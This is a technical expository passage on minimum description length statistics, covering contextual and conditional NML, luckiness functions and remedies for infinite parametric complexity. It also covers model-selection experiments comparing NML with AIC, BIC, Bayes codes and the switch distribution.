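If the forecaster knows all the covariates $x^n$ in advance, she does not have to predict them. Each member of the model then defines a distribution over the responses $y^n$, and Shtar'kov's theorem applies with the sum

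$$C(x^n) = \sum_{y^n} \max_\theta p_\theta(y^n \mid x^n).$$

Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts*, call this the *conditional Shtarkov sum*. For tests at 2 kg and 3 kg, three results are possible: both threads break, only the second breaks, or neither does. For each result, some member of the model gives it probability 1, so the sum is 3 and the minimax regret is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. If both tests use 2 kg, only two results are possible and the minimax regret is 1 bit. The complexity of a regression model therefore depends on the covariate values in the data.

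### Covariates revealed step by step

The forecaster's task is harder if she learns each load only just before the test, because an opponent can then choose the second load after seeing the first result. He starts with 2 kg, then tries 1 kg if the thread breaks or 3 kg if it holds. All four combinations of results are now possible, and each identifies a different breaking load. Each combination has a maximized likelihood of 1, so the maximized likelihoods sum to 4 and the minimax regret is 2 bits.

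A plan of this kind is a *context tree*, which specifies the next covariate after every possible series of responses. If $x(y^n)$ denotes the covariates along the path that the responses $y^n$ follow, the *contextual Shtarkov sum* is

$$C(x) = \sum_{y^n} \max_\theta p_\theta\!\left(y^n \mid x(y^n)\right).$$

Liu and colleagues proved that the minimax regret is the logarithm of the largest such sum over all context trees. Their theorem holds for any model with a finite set of possible responses, including models whose members predict from earlier data.

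The earlier argument about random sources also applies to a single tree. An opponent who moves first does best by drawing the responses in proportion to their maximized likelihoods, which forces an average regret of $\log C(x)$. Most of the rest of the proof shows that the opponent gains nothing from moving second.

Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025) show in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* that an opponent gains nothing by adapting to the forecasts. He can force just as much regret with a tree that depends only on the responses, even if the forecaster knows the tree. They warn that the best forecasts against that particular tree may still do badly when the opponent departs from it.

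*Contextual NML*, the optimal forecasting rule of Liu and colleagues, accounts for such departures. After seeing the current covariate, the forecaster finds, for each possible response, the largest Shtarkov sum that any continuation could produce. She then gives each response a probability proportional to its sum. If the first load is 2 kg, two breaking loads remain possible whether the thread breaks or holds, and one more test can separate them. Both sums are 2, so she gives each result a probability of 1/2.

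With a first load of 1 kg, a break settles the question and leaves a sum of 1, while a thread that holds leaves a sum of 2, so the forecaster gives a break a probability of 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. Without covariates this rule reduces to ordinary NML, but with covariates its regret can vary with the data. For example, after a break at 2 kg, a second test at 1 kg brings the regret to 2 bits, while a second test at 3 kg leaves it at 1 bit because the thread is certain to break.

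Using ordinary NML for a guessed list of covariates can be worse. A forecaster who expects loads of 2 kg and 3 kg assigns probability 1/3 to a break in the first test. If the thread breaks and the next load is 1 kg, her best choice is to assign probability 1/2 to each result, which brings her regret to 2.58 bits.

Minimax regret can be much larger when covariates are chosen adaptively than when they are fixed in advance. Suppose there are 1023 possible test loads and 1024 possible breaking points. Ten tests at fixed loads have at most 11 possible sequences of results, so the minimax regret is at most 3.46 bits. An opponent who chooses each load to halve the remaining range of breaking points can produce all 1024 sequences and force a regret of 10 bits. This equals the regret from predicting ten tosses of a fair coin when some member of the model predicts every toss correctly.

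### How fast the regret grows

The largest sum over all context trees can rarely be computed, so researchers look for bounds. Jia and colleagues count how many representative predictors are needed so that, for every member of the model and every sequence, some representative stays close to that member at every step. They measure closeness by the difference between the square roots of the probabilities. On this scale, the step from 0.01 to 0.02 is about six times as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.51. This suits log loss, which changes more for an error of a given size when the probability is small.

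Suppose the logarithm of this number grows like $\alpha^{-p}$ as the permitted difference $\alpha$ shrinks. For two possible responses, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the minimax regret is then at most of order

$$n^{p/(p+2)} \ \text{ if } p \le 2, \qquad n^{(p-1)/p} \ \text{ if } p > 2.$$

The first rate is exact up to logarithmic factors when the count actually grows at that speed. For $p > 2$, some models reach the second rate, but the general lower bound is smaller.

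In one test case, the probability of a positive response is $(1 + \langle w, x\rangle)/2$, where the covariate $x$ and the parameter $w$ are vectors of length at most 1 with infinitely many coordinates. Here $p = 2$, so the regret grows roughly as $\sqrt n$. Earlier bounds of the same general type gave $n^{3/4}$ and then $n^{2/3}$, although a specially designed algorithm had already achieved $\sqrt n$. Liu and colleagues proved that the regret is at least $\sqrt n/4$ nats, even when the forecaster knows the covariates in advance.

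The new measure does not work for every model. Jia and colleagues give the example of renewal processes, in which the waiting times between events are independent. The minimax regret for these processes is known to grow as $\sqrt n$, but the logarithm of the number of representatives is at least of order $n$, so the bound is far too high.

### Choosing a model from finished data

Most of these difficulties do not affect model selection once the data are complete. The statistician knows $n$ and needs only the total code length of the observed sequence. For categorical data, the fast methods for the Shtarkov sum provide this length directly, whereas sequential prediction also requires the probabilities of unfinished sequences. In a regression with a fixed design, the covariates are known, and the conditional Shtarkov sum is the right one to use.

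How the data were collected can still matter. Suppose someone tosses a coin until the first head, but at most three times, and gets TTH. The possible data sets are H, TH, TTH and TTT, and their Shtarkov sum is 2.40. The complexity is therefore 1.26 bits, compared with 1.53 bits for an experiment with exactly three tosses.

Experiments that choose covariates based on earlier responses need the same care. The complexity of the thread model is 1.58 bits if the loads of 2 kg and 1 kg were fixed in advance, but 2 bits if the experimenter used the halving plan. The plan already specifies a context tree, so there is no need to search for the worst one. When the covariates are the earlier outcomes, as in a time series model that predicts each value from the previous ones, the problem reduces to ordinary NML over whole sequences.

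Statisticians can also use the sequential method to choose models. Rissanen, Roos and Myllymäki (2010), in *Model selection by sequentially normalized least squares*, measure how far each response lies from a regression fitted to the data up to and including that response. Their criterion is exact and quick to compute, and it has no adjustable settings. They prove that it approaches the best possible logarithmic prediction error when the covariates are fixed or determined by the observed data. Määttä, Schmidt and Roos, in *Subset selection in linear regression using sequentially normalized least squares*, prove that it selects the right variables either as the sample grows or as the noise shrinks in a sample of fixed size.

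However, a sequential NML score, like a plug-in code length, can depend on the order of the data. For example, HHT and HTH get different scores. If a finished data set has no natural order, this is a reason to prefer ordinary NML whenever one can compute it.

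## What can be done when the worst-case regret is infinite?

Ordinary NML does not exist for many widely used statistical models. According to Grünwald and Roos, the Shtarkov sum or integral is infinite for almost every parametric model whose outcomes have no upper limit, including the normal model. Every distribution then has infinite worst-case regret, so the minimax rule cannot distinguish between them. The remedies either restrict the problem so that the worst-case regret is finite or allow the regret to depend on the data.

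### How the integral diverges

Take $n$ measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean $\mu$. By the identity that Suzuki and colleagues proved, the Shtarkov integral is the density of the average $\bar x$ at its own center, $\sqrt{n/2\pi}$, integrated over all possible averages. If we count only data sets whose average lies between $-A$ and $A$, it is

$$\int_{-A}^{A}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\,d\mu = 2A\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}.$$

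For 100 measurements, the integral is 79.8 when $A$ is 10 and 7979 when $A$ is 1000. The complexity rises by 4.6 nats, from 4.38 to 8.98, although the data and their best-fitting mean stay the same. The integral grows without limit as $A$ grows, because it is roughly the number of distinguishable means, and an infinitely long line contains infinitely many of them.

Counts can cause the same problem. Suppose someone tosses a coin until the first head and needs $x$ tosses. The best-fitting probability of heads is $1/x$, which gives this result a probability of $(1-1/x)^{x-1}/x$. For large $x$ this is close to $1/(ex)$, so the sum over all $x$ is infinite. Each tenfold increase in the largest count included adds about 0.85 to the sum. Luosto (2013), in *Normalized Maximum Likelihood Methods for Clustering and Density Estimation*, proves that the sum also diverges for any number of repetitions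 of this experiment.

The integral grows more slowly in some models. For exponentially distributed waiting times, Suzuki and colleagues give an integral proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the largest allowed mean to the smallest. Widening the range from 0.1–10 to 0.001–1000 triples the integral, which adds only 1.1 nats to the complexity.

### Setting bounds in advance

The simplest remedy is to restrict the parameters. If $\mu$ must lie between $-A$ and $A$, a data set with an average above $A$ has $A$ as its best-fitting mean. Together, these data sets add 1/2 to the integral, and those with an average below $-A$ add another 1/2, so the total is $2A\sqrt{n/2\pi} + 1$. One can instead exclude data sets with an average outside the range, which removes the extra 1. The two versions give almost the same code length inside the range, but the second has no codewords for data outside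 it.

Bounding the parameters gives a smaller model for which Shtar'kov's theorem holds in full. But when the average falls outside the range $[-A, A]$, the regret relative to the original model is larger by $n(|\bar x| - A)^2/2$ nats. For 100 measurements with an average of 12 and a bound of 10, the increase is 200 nats.

Very wide bounds prevent this but increase the complexity penalty for every additional parameter. Suppose two laboratories each take 50 measurements with variance 1, and their averages differ by 0.7, or 3.5 standard errors. Giving each laboratory its own mean improves the fit by 6.1 nats and increases the complexity by about $\ln(2A) + 0.69$ nats. This increase is 3.7 nats when $A = 10$, so MDL selects separate means, but 8.3 nats when $A = 1000$, so MDL selects a common mean. Luosto describes an extreme case in clustering, where each cluster adds a constant that depends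 only on the bounds. For any data set, one can choose bounds so wide that the shortest description puts all the points in a single cluster.

A bound is easier to defend if it describes the experiment. Luosto considers an experimenter who stops after a set number of tosses if no head has appeared, and records that result. There are then finitely many possible results, so the NML distribution exists even when the bias can take any value from 0 to 1. The Shtarkov sum still depends on the limit. For a single trial, it is 2.84 with a limit of ten tosses and 4.53 with a limit of 1000.

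### Letting the data choose the bound

A sender can state $A$ at the start of the message instead of fixing it in advance. Let the possible bounds be $A = 2^b$ for $b = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and encode $b$ with the code for whole numbers that takes $2\log_2 b + 1$ bits. If 100 measurements have an average of 5, the sender uses $A = 8$. Encoding $b = 3$ takes 2.9 nats and the NML code for this range has a regret of 4.2 nats, for a total of 7.0. An average of 900 requires $A = 1024$, for a total of 14.3 nats.

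The regret is now finite for every data set, but it grows as the average moves away from zero. Like other two-part codes, this one is slightly wasteful. De Rooij defends such codes by a weaker standard than minimax regret. Under this standard, the regret on any bounded part of the parameter space away from the edges should exceed that part's own minimax regret by only a small amount, such as a multiple of $\ln\ln n$. Many codes meet this standard, so it does not determine which one to use.

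Lanterman criticizes this freedom. Different sequences of ranges lead to different stochastic complexities for the same data, and he notes that Rissanen chose his ranges to make the integral easy to compute. With the code above, the description length even depends on the temperature scale. An average of 20 degrees Celsius requires $A = 32$, while the same temperature in kelvins, 293, requires $A = 512$. For a model with an unknown mean, switching to kelvins makes the description 3.9 nats longer, although only the zero point of the scale has changed.

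Rissanen's *renormalized maximum likelihood* treats the bound as another parameter. Each $A$ has its own NML distribution, and these distributions form a new model with $A$ as its parameter. The best-fitting $A$ is the smallest one that includes the data, so for the normal mean it is $|\bar x|$. Rissanen then normalizes a second time, over all data sets. The new integral is

$$\int \frac{\sqrt{n/2\pi}}{2|t|\sqrt{n/2\pi}}\,dt = \int\frac{dt}{2|t|},$$

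where $t$ runs over the possible averages. This integral is infinite too, and it diverges near zero as well as far from it, but only logarithmically. If $|\bar x|$ must lie between 0.1 and 10, the integral is 4.6. Raising the upper limit to 1000 doubles it, which adds 0.69 nats instead of the original 4.6.

The statistician can treat the new limits as parameters and normalize again. Lanterman reports that Rissanen obtained an exact formula for linear regression after applying NML three times, but he doubts that the method will work as well elsewhere. In *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* (2005), de Rooij and Grünwald tried it on the Poisson and geometric models. They found that both models still had infinite complexity after one renormalization, and they did not manage a second.

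Where renormalization succeeds, it reduces the influence of the bounds and gives another minimax solution. But the regret it minimizes is relative to the best of the bounded NML distributions, not the best-fitting member of the original model.

### Setting the first observations aside

Conditional NML, which takes the first $j$ observations as given, avoids the infinite integral in another way. Its distribution for the rest is

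$$p(x_{j+1}, \dots, x_n \mid x^j) = \frac{m(x^n)}{\int m(x^j, y)\,dy},$$

where $m$ is the maximized likelihood and $y$ runs over all possible continuations. The estimate still uses all the data. Shtar'kov's proof applies to the continuations, so no other distribution for them has a smaller worst-case regret relative to this fit. The guarantee does not cover the cost of describing the first $j$ observations.

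For the normal mean, one observation is enough to make the integral finite. The code length of the other $n-1$ is then

$$-\ln m(x^n) + \frac12\ln\frac{n}{2\pi} \text{ nats}.$$

The term $\ln(2A)$ disappears and there is no need to choose a bound, because the first measurement already shows roughly where the mean is. If the variance of the normal model is also unknown, at least two different observations are needed, since a normal distribution with a variance near zero can fit a single observation arbitrarily well.

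When statisticians compare several models this way, they must set aside the same observations for every model. In the laboratory example, the model with separate means needs one measurement from each laboratory. If these two measurements differ by $\delta$, MDL selects separate means by a margin of $4.2 - \delta^2/4$ nats. The margin is 3.9 nats for a difference of 1, and MDL selects the common mean only if the difference exceeds about 4.1. The calculation uses no bound, but the result depends on which measurements come first.

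De Rooij prefers this dependence to a bound chosen by the scientist, because it comes from an arbitrary property of the data rather than an arbitrary decision. He also mentions that it can be reduced by conditioning on each observation in turn and taking the mean or median of the resulting code lengths.

Bayesians have a similar method for *improper* priors, whose total weight is infinite. One example is the flat Jeffreys prior for a normal mean. It cannot produce a distribution for the whole data set, but updating it on the first observation gives an ordinary prior. The resulting code matches conditional NML for the normal mean but not for the Poisson and geometric models, where de Rooij and Grünwald use the Bayes code. They justify this choice with a result by Feng Liang and Andrew Barron on *expected* excess code length given the first observation. That result covers only models in which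 the parameter shifts or rescales the distribution, so de Rooij and Grünwald call their justification tentative.

### Weighting by a luckiness function

The most general remedy keeps all the parameter values and all the data but no longer demands the same regret everywhere. It is the weighted form of NML that has two-part codes as a special case, with a luckiness function $v(\theta)$ as the weight on each parameter value. The Shtarkov integral becomes

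$$C_v = \int \max_\theta\left[p_\theta(y^n)\,v(\theta)\right]dy^n.$$

Any weights that make $C_v$ finite are allowed. The resulting distribution solves the problem

$$\min_q\max_{x^n}\ln\frac{\max_\theta\left[p_\theta(x^n)\,v(\theta)\right]}{q(x^n)}.$$

The proof is the same as for ordinary NML, with the weighted maximum in place of $m(x^n)$, and the minimax value is $\ln C_v$. The *ordinary* regret, however, varies with the data. It is at most

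$$\ln C_v - \ln v(\hat\theta),$$

and it comes close to this figure when the weight hardly changes among parameter values that fit the data well. The statistician thus chooses how the regret should vary with the estimate, and $C_v$ sets its overall level. She is lucky if the estimate falls where the weight is high, since the regret is then small.

For the normal mean, one weight is $v(\mu) = e^{-\mu^2/200}$, which has the shape of a normal curve with standard deviation 10. Another is $v(\mu) = 1/(1 + \mu^2/100)$, which falls much more slowly. The table compares the regret in nats for these two weights and for the bounded codes, with 100 measurements.

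| Method | Average 0 | Average 30 | Average 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bounded by 10 | 4.4 | 20,004 | about 40 million |
| Mean bounded by 1000 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Bound encoded first | 3.5 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| Normal-shaped weight | 4.6 | 9.1 | 4054 |
| Slowly falling weight | 4.8 | 7.1 | 13.8 |

The slowly falling weight gives 0.4 nats more regret than the bound of 10 when the average is zero, but it avoids the enormous regrets far from zero. Luosto uses the same reasoning to design codes for clustering. He keeps the regret constant while the estimated location is within a chosen distance of zero and lets it grow extremely slowly beyond that. When the spread of the data is also unknown, he also sets a minimum spread, which he justifies by the limited precision of real measurements.

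Luckiness functions look like priors, and some give exactly the same code. The normal-shaped weight above is equivalent to a Bayes mixture with a normal prior of standard deviation 10. But a luckiness function doesn't have to have a finite total. For the Poisson model with mean $\mu$, the weight $1/(1+\mu)$ has an infinite total, so it cannot be a prior density. Rissanen's formula for the complexity multiplies the weight by the square root of the Fisher information, here $1/\sqrt\mu$, and

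$$\int_0^\infty\frac{d\mu}{(1+\mu)\sqrt\mu} = \pi,$$

so the complexity is finite. Multiplying the weights by a constant also has no effect on the distribution.

The larger difference is what the weights mean. Grünwald and Roos explain that a Bayesian who gives a parameter value a high prior weight considers it likely, or at least thinks it best to act as if it were. A statistician who gives it a high luckiness weight is only choosing where she wants good results from a small sample. She may favor small means because large ones are rare in her applications, but she may also do so for convenience, without believing that the mean is small.

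Luosto objects to the version in which the weights form a density that multiplies the members of the model. He points out that the aim of MDL was to minimize worst-case regret relative to the original model, and that this version minimizes it relative to a different collection of functions. He is right about the mathematics, since the minimax problem above has the weights in its numerator. But his objection does not provide a better alternative, because no distribution has a finite worst-case regret relative to the original model. The regret of Luosto's own codes also varies with the estimate.

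### An experiment with counts

De Rooij and Grünwald tested several of these remedies on the choice between the Poisson and geometric models. With mean $\mu$, the two models give a count $x$ the probabilities

$$\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^x}{x!} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mu^x}{(\mu+1)^{x+1}}.$$

The Poisson and geometric models each have one parameter, estimated by the average count, and both have infinite complexity. Placing the same upper bound $\mu^*$ on the mean affects the two models differently, so its effects do not cancel when they are compared. The integral in Rissanen's formula is $2\sqrt{\mu^*}$ for the Poisson model and $2\ln(\sqrt{\mu^*} + \sqrt{\mu^*+1})$ for the geometric model, and the difference between the penalties grows without limit as $\mu^*$ increases.

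| Largest mean allowed | Extra penalty on the Poisson model (nats) | Likelihood ratio needed to select it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| 1000 | 2.03 | 7.6 |

The counts 2, 2, 5 and 7 have an average of 4, and their maximized likelihood is 4.4 times as high under the Poisson model as under the geometric model. A limit of 10 or 100 leads to the Poisson model, but a limit of 1000 leads to the geometric model, even though all three limits are well above the average. A statistician can therefore make the bias toward the geometric model as strong as she likes by raising the limit.

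The experiment used artificial samples of up to 30 counts from Poisson and geometric distributions with equal means. De Rooij and Grünwald compared the maximized likelihood, restricted NML with the three limits in the table, NML with an encoded range, the sequential plug-in code and the Bayes code with the improper Jeffreys prior. They computed the NML scores with Rissanen's formula. Their baseline was a criterion that was given the true mean.

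The biases had the same directions as in the later simulations by Kotłowski and colleagues. The maximized likelihood misclassified geometric samples about four times as often as Poisson samples at a mean of 4, and about twenty times as often at a mean of 16. The plug-in code's bias toward the geometric model grows with the sample size. With 30 counts and a mean of 4, it misclassified Poisson samples about seven times as often as geometric ones. When half the samples came from each model, it made more errors than any other criterion. Even when only a tenth of the samples were Poisson, its overall error rate was higher than the baseline's once the samples had 25 counts.

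Restricted NML's performance ranged from good to very poor, depending on the limit. With a limit of 1000, it penalized the Poisson model too heavily and had the largest bias toward the geometric model until the plug-in code's bias became larger. The Bayes code and NML with an encoded range did reasonably well in every test. Error rates fell at roughly the same pace as the baseline's for every criterion except the plug-in code.

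The encoded range probably succeeded in part because its penalty adapts to the data. De Rooij and Grünwald divided the means into ranges, and their formulas give an extra penalty on the Poisson model of, for example, 0.68 nats in the range 2 to 4 and 1.26 nats in the range 8 to 16. The maximized likelihood's bias toward the Poisson model also grew with the mean, so a correction that grows with the mean is more suitable than a single threshold.

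The experiment also tested *calibration*. Of the samples for which a criterion assigns the geometric model a probability of 0.8, about 80 percent should come from that model. The researchers converted code lengths to probabilities and used samples of eight counts with a mean of 8, half from each model. When the maximized likelihood assigned the Poisson model a probability of about 0.5, only about 20 percent of the samples were Poisson. De Rooij reports that when the plug-in code assigned the geometric model a probability of 0.8, about 60 percent of the samples were Poisson. The Bayes code was better calibrated than NML with an encoded range, and de Rooij and Grünwald judged it the most dependable method overall.

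On the counts 2, 2, 5 and 7, the Bayes code selects the Poisson model whichever count comes first. The margin is 0.96 nats if the first count is 2, 0.59 if it is 5 and 0.44 if it is 7, so the order considerably changes the strength of the evidence in such a small sample.

The evidence for the Bayes code comes from a single pair of one-parameter models, one of which was always the true model. De Rooij calls it a toy problem in which all the criteria did extremely well, with small but distinct differences. The plug-in code did badly even though its code length is always finite, so a finite code length is not enough. The results give less support to the minimax argument for restricted NML, because the limit acted only as a threshold on the likelihood ratio. De Rooij and Grünwald suggest that, where possible, one of the best ways to design a criterion may be to adjust such a threshold until the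 probabilities are well calibrated.

### Does the subjective choice return?

NML appealed to Rissanen partly because it removed the statistician's choice of a code or a prior. In 1996 he wrote that it concluded a decade-long search. De Rooij quotes Lanterman's reply, from a text on the Poisson and geometric models, that "we may have to postpone concluding the search just a while longer". De Rooij agrees that codes whose regret depends on the estimate introduce "an element of subjectivity", and Luosto says no solution for such models can be free of all assumptions.

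Grünwald and Roos accept that the user has to choose a luckiness function and that the choice is often partly subjective. Their reply is that there is usually a best default. If the Shtarkov sum is finite and the statistician has no relevant knowledge or preference, she should use equal weights. If it is infinite, she should set aside the first $j$ observations and use their likelihood as the weight:

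$$v(\theta) = p_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_j).$$

This choice turns NML with luckiness into the conditional NML described above. The observations indicate which parameter values should get a high weight, so the statistician does not have to specify a range, a scale or a zero point.

The default answers much of Lanterman's criticism. Two statisticians who analyze the same temperature series with the same candidate models and set aside the same number of observations will get the same result, whether they use Celsius or kelvins. If the data have no natural order, they still have to agree on which observations to set aside or how to average over the possibilities. They also have to agree on $j$, which must be large enough for every candidate. Adding a complicated third model can change the evidence between the first two, because more observations then have to be set aside for all three.

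These remaining choices are usually less harmful than the choice of a bound. Moving a bound from 10 to 1000 reversed the decision about the two laboratories. Conditioning reverses it only if the two opening measurements differ by more than about 4.1, which has a probability of less than 1 percent if the true means differ by 0.7. But for a normal mean, the default gives the same code that a Bayesian gets from an improper prior and one observation, so NML is no more objective than the Bayesian method there. The minimax argument also doesn't justify ignoring a model's performance on the opening observations. De Rooij and Grünwald end their study by asking what exactly we should optimise if the worst-case regret cannot be minimized.

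## How often does NML choose the better model?

NML keeps each model's code length within a fixed distance of that of its best-fitting member, but the model with the shortest code length may still be the wrong one. With only ten tosses, for example, NML selects the fair-coin model more often than not even when the probability of heads is 0.7.

Which model is better also depends on the purpose. Suppose measurements have variance 1 and a true mean of 0.1. A model that fixes the mean at zero is false, and the squared error of its mean is 0.01. A model that estimates the mean from $n$ measurements contains the truth, but the expected squared error of its mean is $1/n$. With 50 measurements this is 0.02, so the false model predicts better on average. The true model predicts better only with more than 100 measurements.

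Two common methods are designed for prediction. The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike proposed in 1973, adds one nat per parameter to the misfit to estimate how well the fitted model will predict new data. *Leave-one-out cross-validation* predicts each observation from a model fitted to all the others and adds up the losses. In large samples, cross-validation tends to behave like AIC, while NML and Bayes factors behave like BIC, whose penalty per parameter grows as $\frac12\ln n$.

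### Results for large samples

*NML, Bayes and true distributions* (Grünwald and Navarro, 2009) compares these methods under different assumptions about the source of the data. The weakest assumption is that the best member of one model keeps achieving a lower average log loss than the best member of any other. The data need not be random. If tosses alternate between heads and tails, the best first-order Markov chain predicts every toss after the first without loss, while the best coin loses 1 bit per toss. The chain's total advantage grows in proportion to $n$ and the penalties grow more slowly, so all the methods eventually select the chain. If one model in any finite list meets this assumption, all the methods eventually select it.

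The methods disagree when a small model predicts as well as a larger one that contains it. NML, BIC and Bayes factors then select the small model once $n$ is large enough, but AIC and cross-validation often do not.

NML, BIC and Bayes factors are *consistent* when the true distribution belongs to one of the models. With probability one, they select, for all large enough $n$, the smallest model that contains the true distribution. This holds for almost every distribution in the models, even if the list of models is infinite.

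Consistency makes NML less likely than AIC to detect a slightly unfair coin. When the coin is fair, NML wrongly selects the unknown-bias model in 11 percent of samples of ten tosses, 2.1 percent of samples of 100 and 0.7 percent of samples of 1000. AIC makes this error in 11, 13 and 15 percent of samples of the same sizes, and the rate approaches 16 percent because AIC's penalty stays at one nat. But if the bias is 0.54, AIC detects it in 87 percent of samples of 1000 tosses, and NML in only 44 percent.

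Often no model is exactly true, but ever larger models come arbitrarily close to the truth. Polynomials, for example, can approximate any continuous curve on an interval. As data accumulate, all the methods select higher degrees and their predictions approach the best possible ones. If the models are regular and the curve is smooth, AIC and cross-validation converge faster than NML, BIC and Bayes factors by a factor of order $\ln n$.

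AIC can fail badly if the curve has jumps or if there are very many models of the same size. Suppose a regression has 1000 irrelevant candidate variables, uncorrelated with one another, and a known noise level. Each variable has a 15.7 percent chance of passing AIC's test, so AIC would select about 157 of them on average. Grünwald and Navarro report that NML, Bayes factors and cross-validation still tend to converge in such cases.

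### Switching to the larger model sooner

Statisticians call the choice between consistency and fast prediction the AIC–BIC dilemma. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2011) describes a psychologist who wants to know how reaction times depend on gender and age. She wants insight into the structure behind her data, which neither consistency nor good prediction alone captures. The paper treats both as sanity checks that her method should pass.

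Van Erven and colleagues attribute the slow convergence of BIC-like methods to what they call the catch-up phenomenon. Their example compares two Markov chain models on the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which uses 84 different characters. The first-order model has 6972 parameters and the second-order model has 585,648. Over the first 26,000 characters, the first-order model's code length is about 7200 bits shorter because the second-order model has so many more parameters to estimate. The second-order model predicts better from then on, but its total code length remains longer until about character 58,000. A criterion that compares total code lengths therefore selects the worse predictor for some 32,000 characters. Van Erven and colleagues used Bayes mixtures with uniform priors, and they report the same effect with the Jeffreys prior.

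The normal mean shows where the logarithmic factor comes from. Estimating a mean $\mu$ pays off for prediction once $\mu^2 > 1/n$. The total code length of the larger model becomes the shorter one, on average and ignoring a bounded term, only when

$$\mu^2 > \frac{\ln n}{n}.$$

For a mean of 0.1, the first condition holds after 100 measurements and the second after about 650.

Van Erven and colleagues respond with the *switch distribution*. It represents the larger of two nested models by a mixture of strategies that begin with the smaller model and change over at different times. If $\bar p_0$ and $\bar p_1$ are the usual representatives of the two models, Grünwald and Roos write it as

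$$p_{\text{switch}}(x^n) = \sum_{i=1}^n \pi(i)\,\bar p_0(x^{i-1})\,\bar p_1(x_i,\dots,x_n \mid x^{i-1}),$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the weight on changing over at outcome $i$, for example $1/(i(i+1))$. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so the code length exceeds that of the best changeover by at most $-\log\pi(i)$. In the *Alice* example, changing over after 26,000 characters costs at most 29.3 bits and saves about 7200.

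Model selection then compares the switch distribution with $\bar p_0$. Van Erven and colleagues prove that this selection method is consistent under mild conditions. They also prove that when the truth lies outside the models but the models can approximate it, the total prediction error grows no faster, in the worst case, than that of any selection rule, including AIC. This result requires that the number of models grow at most polynomially with $n$, which excludes searching all subsets of many variables.

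The dilemma remains when error is measured at each sample size instead of in total. Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no method can be consistent and also achieve the best possible rate at every sample size. The normal mean example shows why, at least for rules that select one model. A consistent rule must estimate the mean as zero unless $\bar x^2$ exceeds some threshold $t_n/n$, where $t_n$ grows without limit. If $\mu^2$ is just below the threshold, the rule often predicts with a mean of zero, and its squared error is then about $t_n/n$ instead of $1/n$. For NML and BIC, $t_n$ is of order $\ln n$. According to Grünwald and Roos, the switch distribution reduces this factor to order $\ln\ln n$. For a million observations, $\ln n$ is 13.8 and $\ln\ln n$ is 2.6.

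Van Erven and colleagues also ran two simulations with polynomials. In one, the true curve was a cubic, the candidates had degrees 0 to 6, and each of 200 runs had up to 1000 observations. AIC had the smallest total prediction error but often selected too high a degree. Three versions of the switch distribution came next, followed by BIC and a Bayes mixture with the Jeffreys prior. The total errors were only about 20 bits, so the differences were small. In the other simulation, the true curve was a step function, which no polynomial matches exactly. BIC and the Bayes mixture selected much lower degrees than the other methods and predicted considerably worse. The simulations did not include NML, but the Bayes mixture is a close substitute for it in this kind of regression.

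### When every model is wrong

Sometimes none of the models contains the truth or can even approximate it. If the list of models is finite and one contains the best available predictor, NML and the other methods still select that model eventually. Grünwald and Navarro explain that with an infinite list, these methods may forever select models that predict worse than the best one by at least some fixed amount. Grünwald and Langford constructed such a case for MDL and Bayesian inference in 2007, using rather artificial models. In 2017, Grünwald and van Ommen found the same failure in ordinary linear regression. They also showed that with a finite list, MDL can select arbitrarily bad models even for fairly large samples before it recovers.

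Grünwald and Roos trace the failure to an inequality behind the consistency proofs. If $p_0$ is the true distribution, any other distribution $p$ satisfies

$$P_0\!\left(\frac{p(X^n)}{p_0(X^n)} \ge K\right) \le \frac1K,$$

because the ratio has an average of at most 1 under $p_0$. A false distribution therefore rarely looks much better than the true one. The proofs need the same protection for the best distribution in the model, but when the model is wrong, that distribution may lack it.

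Suppose a fair coin generates the data and the model contains only the biases 0.3 and 0.8. The bias of 0.3 is closer to the truth in that it has the lower expected log loss. But when the coin lands heads, which is half the time, the bias of 0.8 gives the result 2.67 times as much probability. Under the inequality, this could happen in at most 37.5 percent of tosses. A single competitor of this kind still loses in the long run. But with infinitely many competitors, the proofs no longer rule out that one of them is always ahead by luck.

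One remedy is to raise every likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1, which makes lucky streaks count for less. In the coin example, the average ratio for one toss is 1.48, but with $\eta = 0.2$ it falls to just under 1, and the protection returns. Grünwald and van Ommen proposed an algorithm that learns $\eta$ from the data for Bayesian methods, and Grünwald and Roos think the idea should work for MDL in general. Using this power gives up the ordinary code length, so the result is no longer plain NML. Structural risk minimization methods from statistical learning theory can also handle infinite lists of wrong models, but Grünwald and Navarro note that they tend to perform less than optimally when the truth lies in or near one of the models.

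### Simulated choices between lotteries

In 2026, Cueva simulated data from two theories of risky choice to measure how often NML chooses correctly with 50 observations, which large-sample theory does not determine. In each simulated data set, a person states the *certainty equivalents* of 50 lotteries, the sure amounts they value as much as the lotteries. Under *expected utility*, an amount $x$ has utility $(\omega+x)^\alpha$, where $\omega$ is the person's starting wealth. Under the *dual theory*, the person values money at face value but distorts each probability $p$ into $\exp[-\delta(-\ln p)^\gamma]$. Both theories have two parameters. Cueva generated 10,000 data sets from each theory.

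The first two rows of the table show the results. The other rows come from variants with one parameter per theory and from a comparison of two theories of how people discount future payments. The percentages show how often each method recovered the true theory.

| Comparison | True theory | Penalty (nats) | MDL | AIC and BIC | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parameters each | Expected utility | 1.88 | 99% | 48% | 68% |
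| | Dual theory | 5.12 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| One parameter, balanced lotteries | Expected utility | 2.50 | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| | Dual theory | 2.18 | over 99% | 98% | 97% |
| One parameter, similar payoffs | Expected utility | 0.19 | 99% | 88% | 56% |
| | Dual theory | 2.18 | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| One parameter, similar probabilities | Expected utility | 1.97 | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| | Dual theory | 0.04 | over 99% | 88% | 49% |
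| Discounting over time | Hyperbolic | 4.54 | over 99% | 62% | 58% |
| | Constant sensitivity | 5.95 | 90% | over 99% | 90% |

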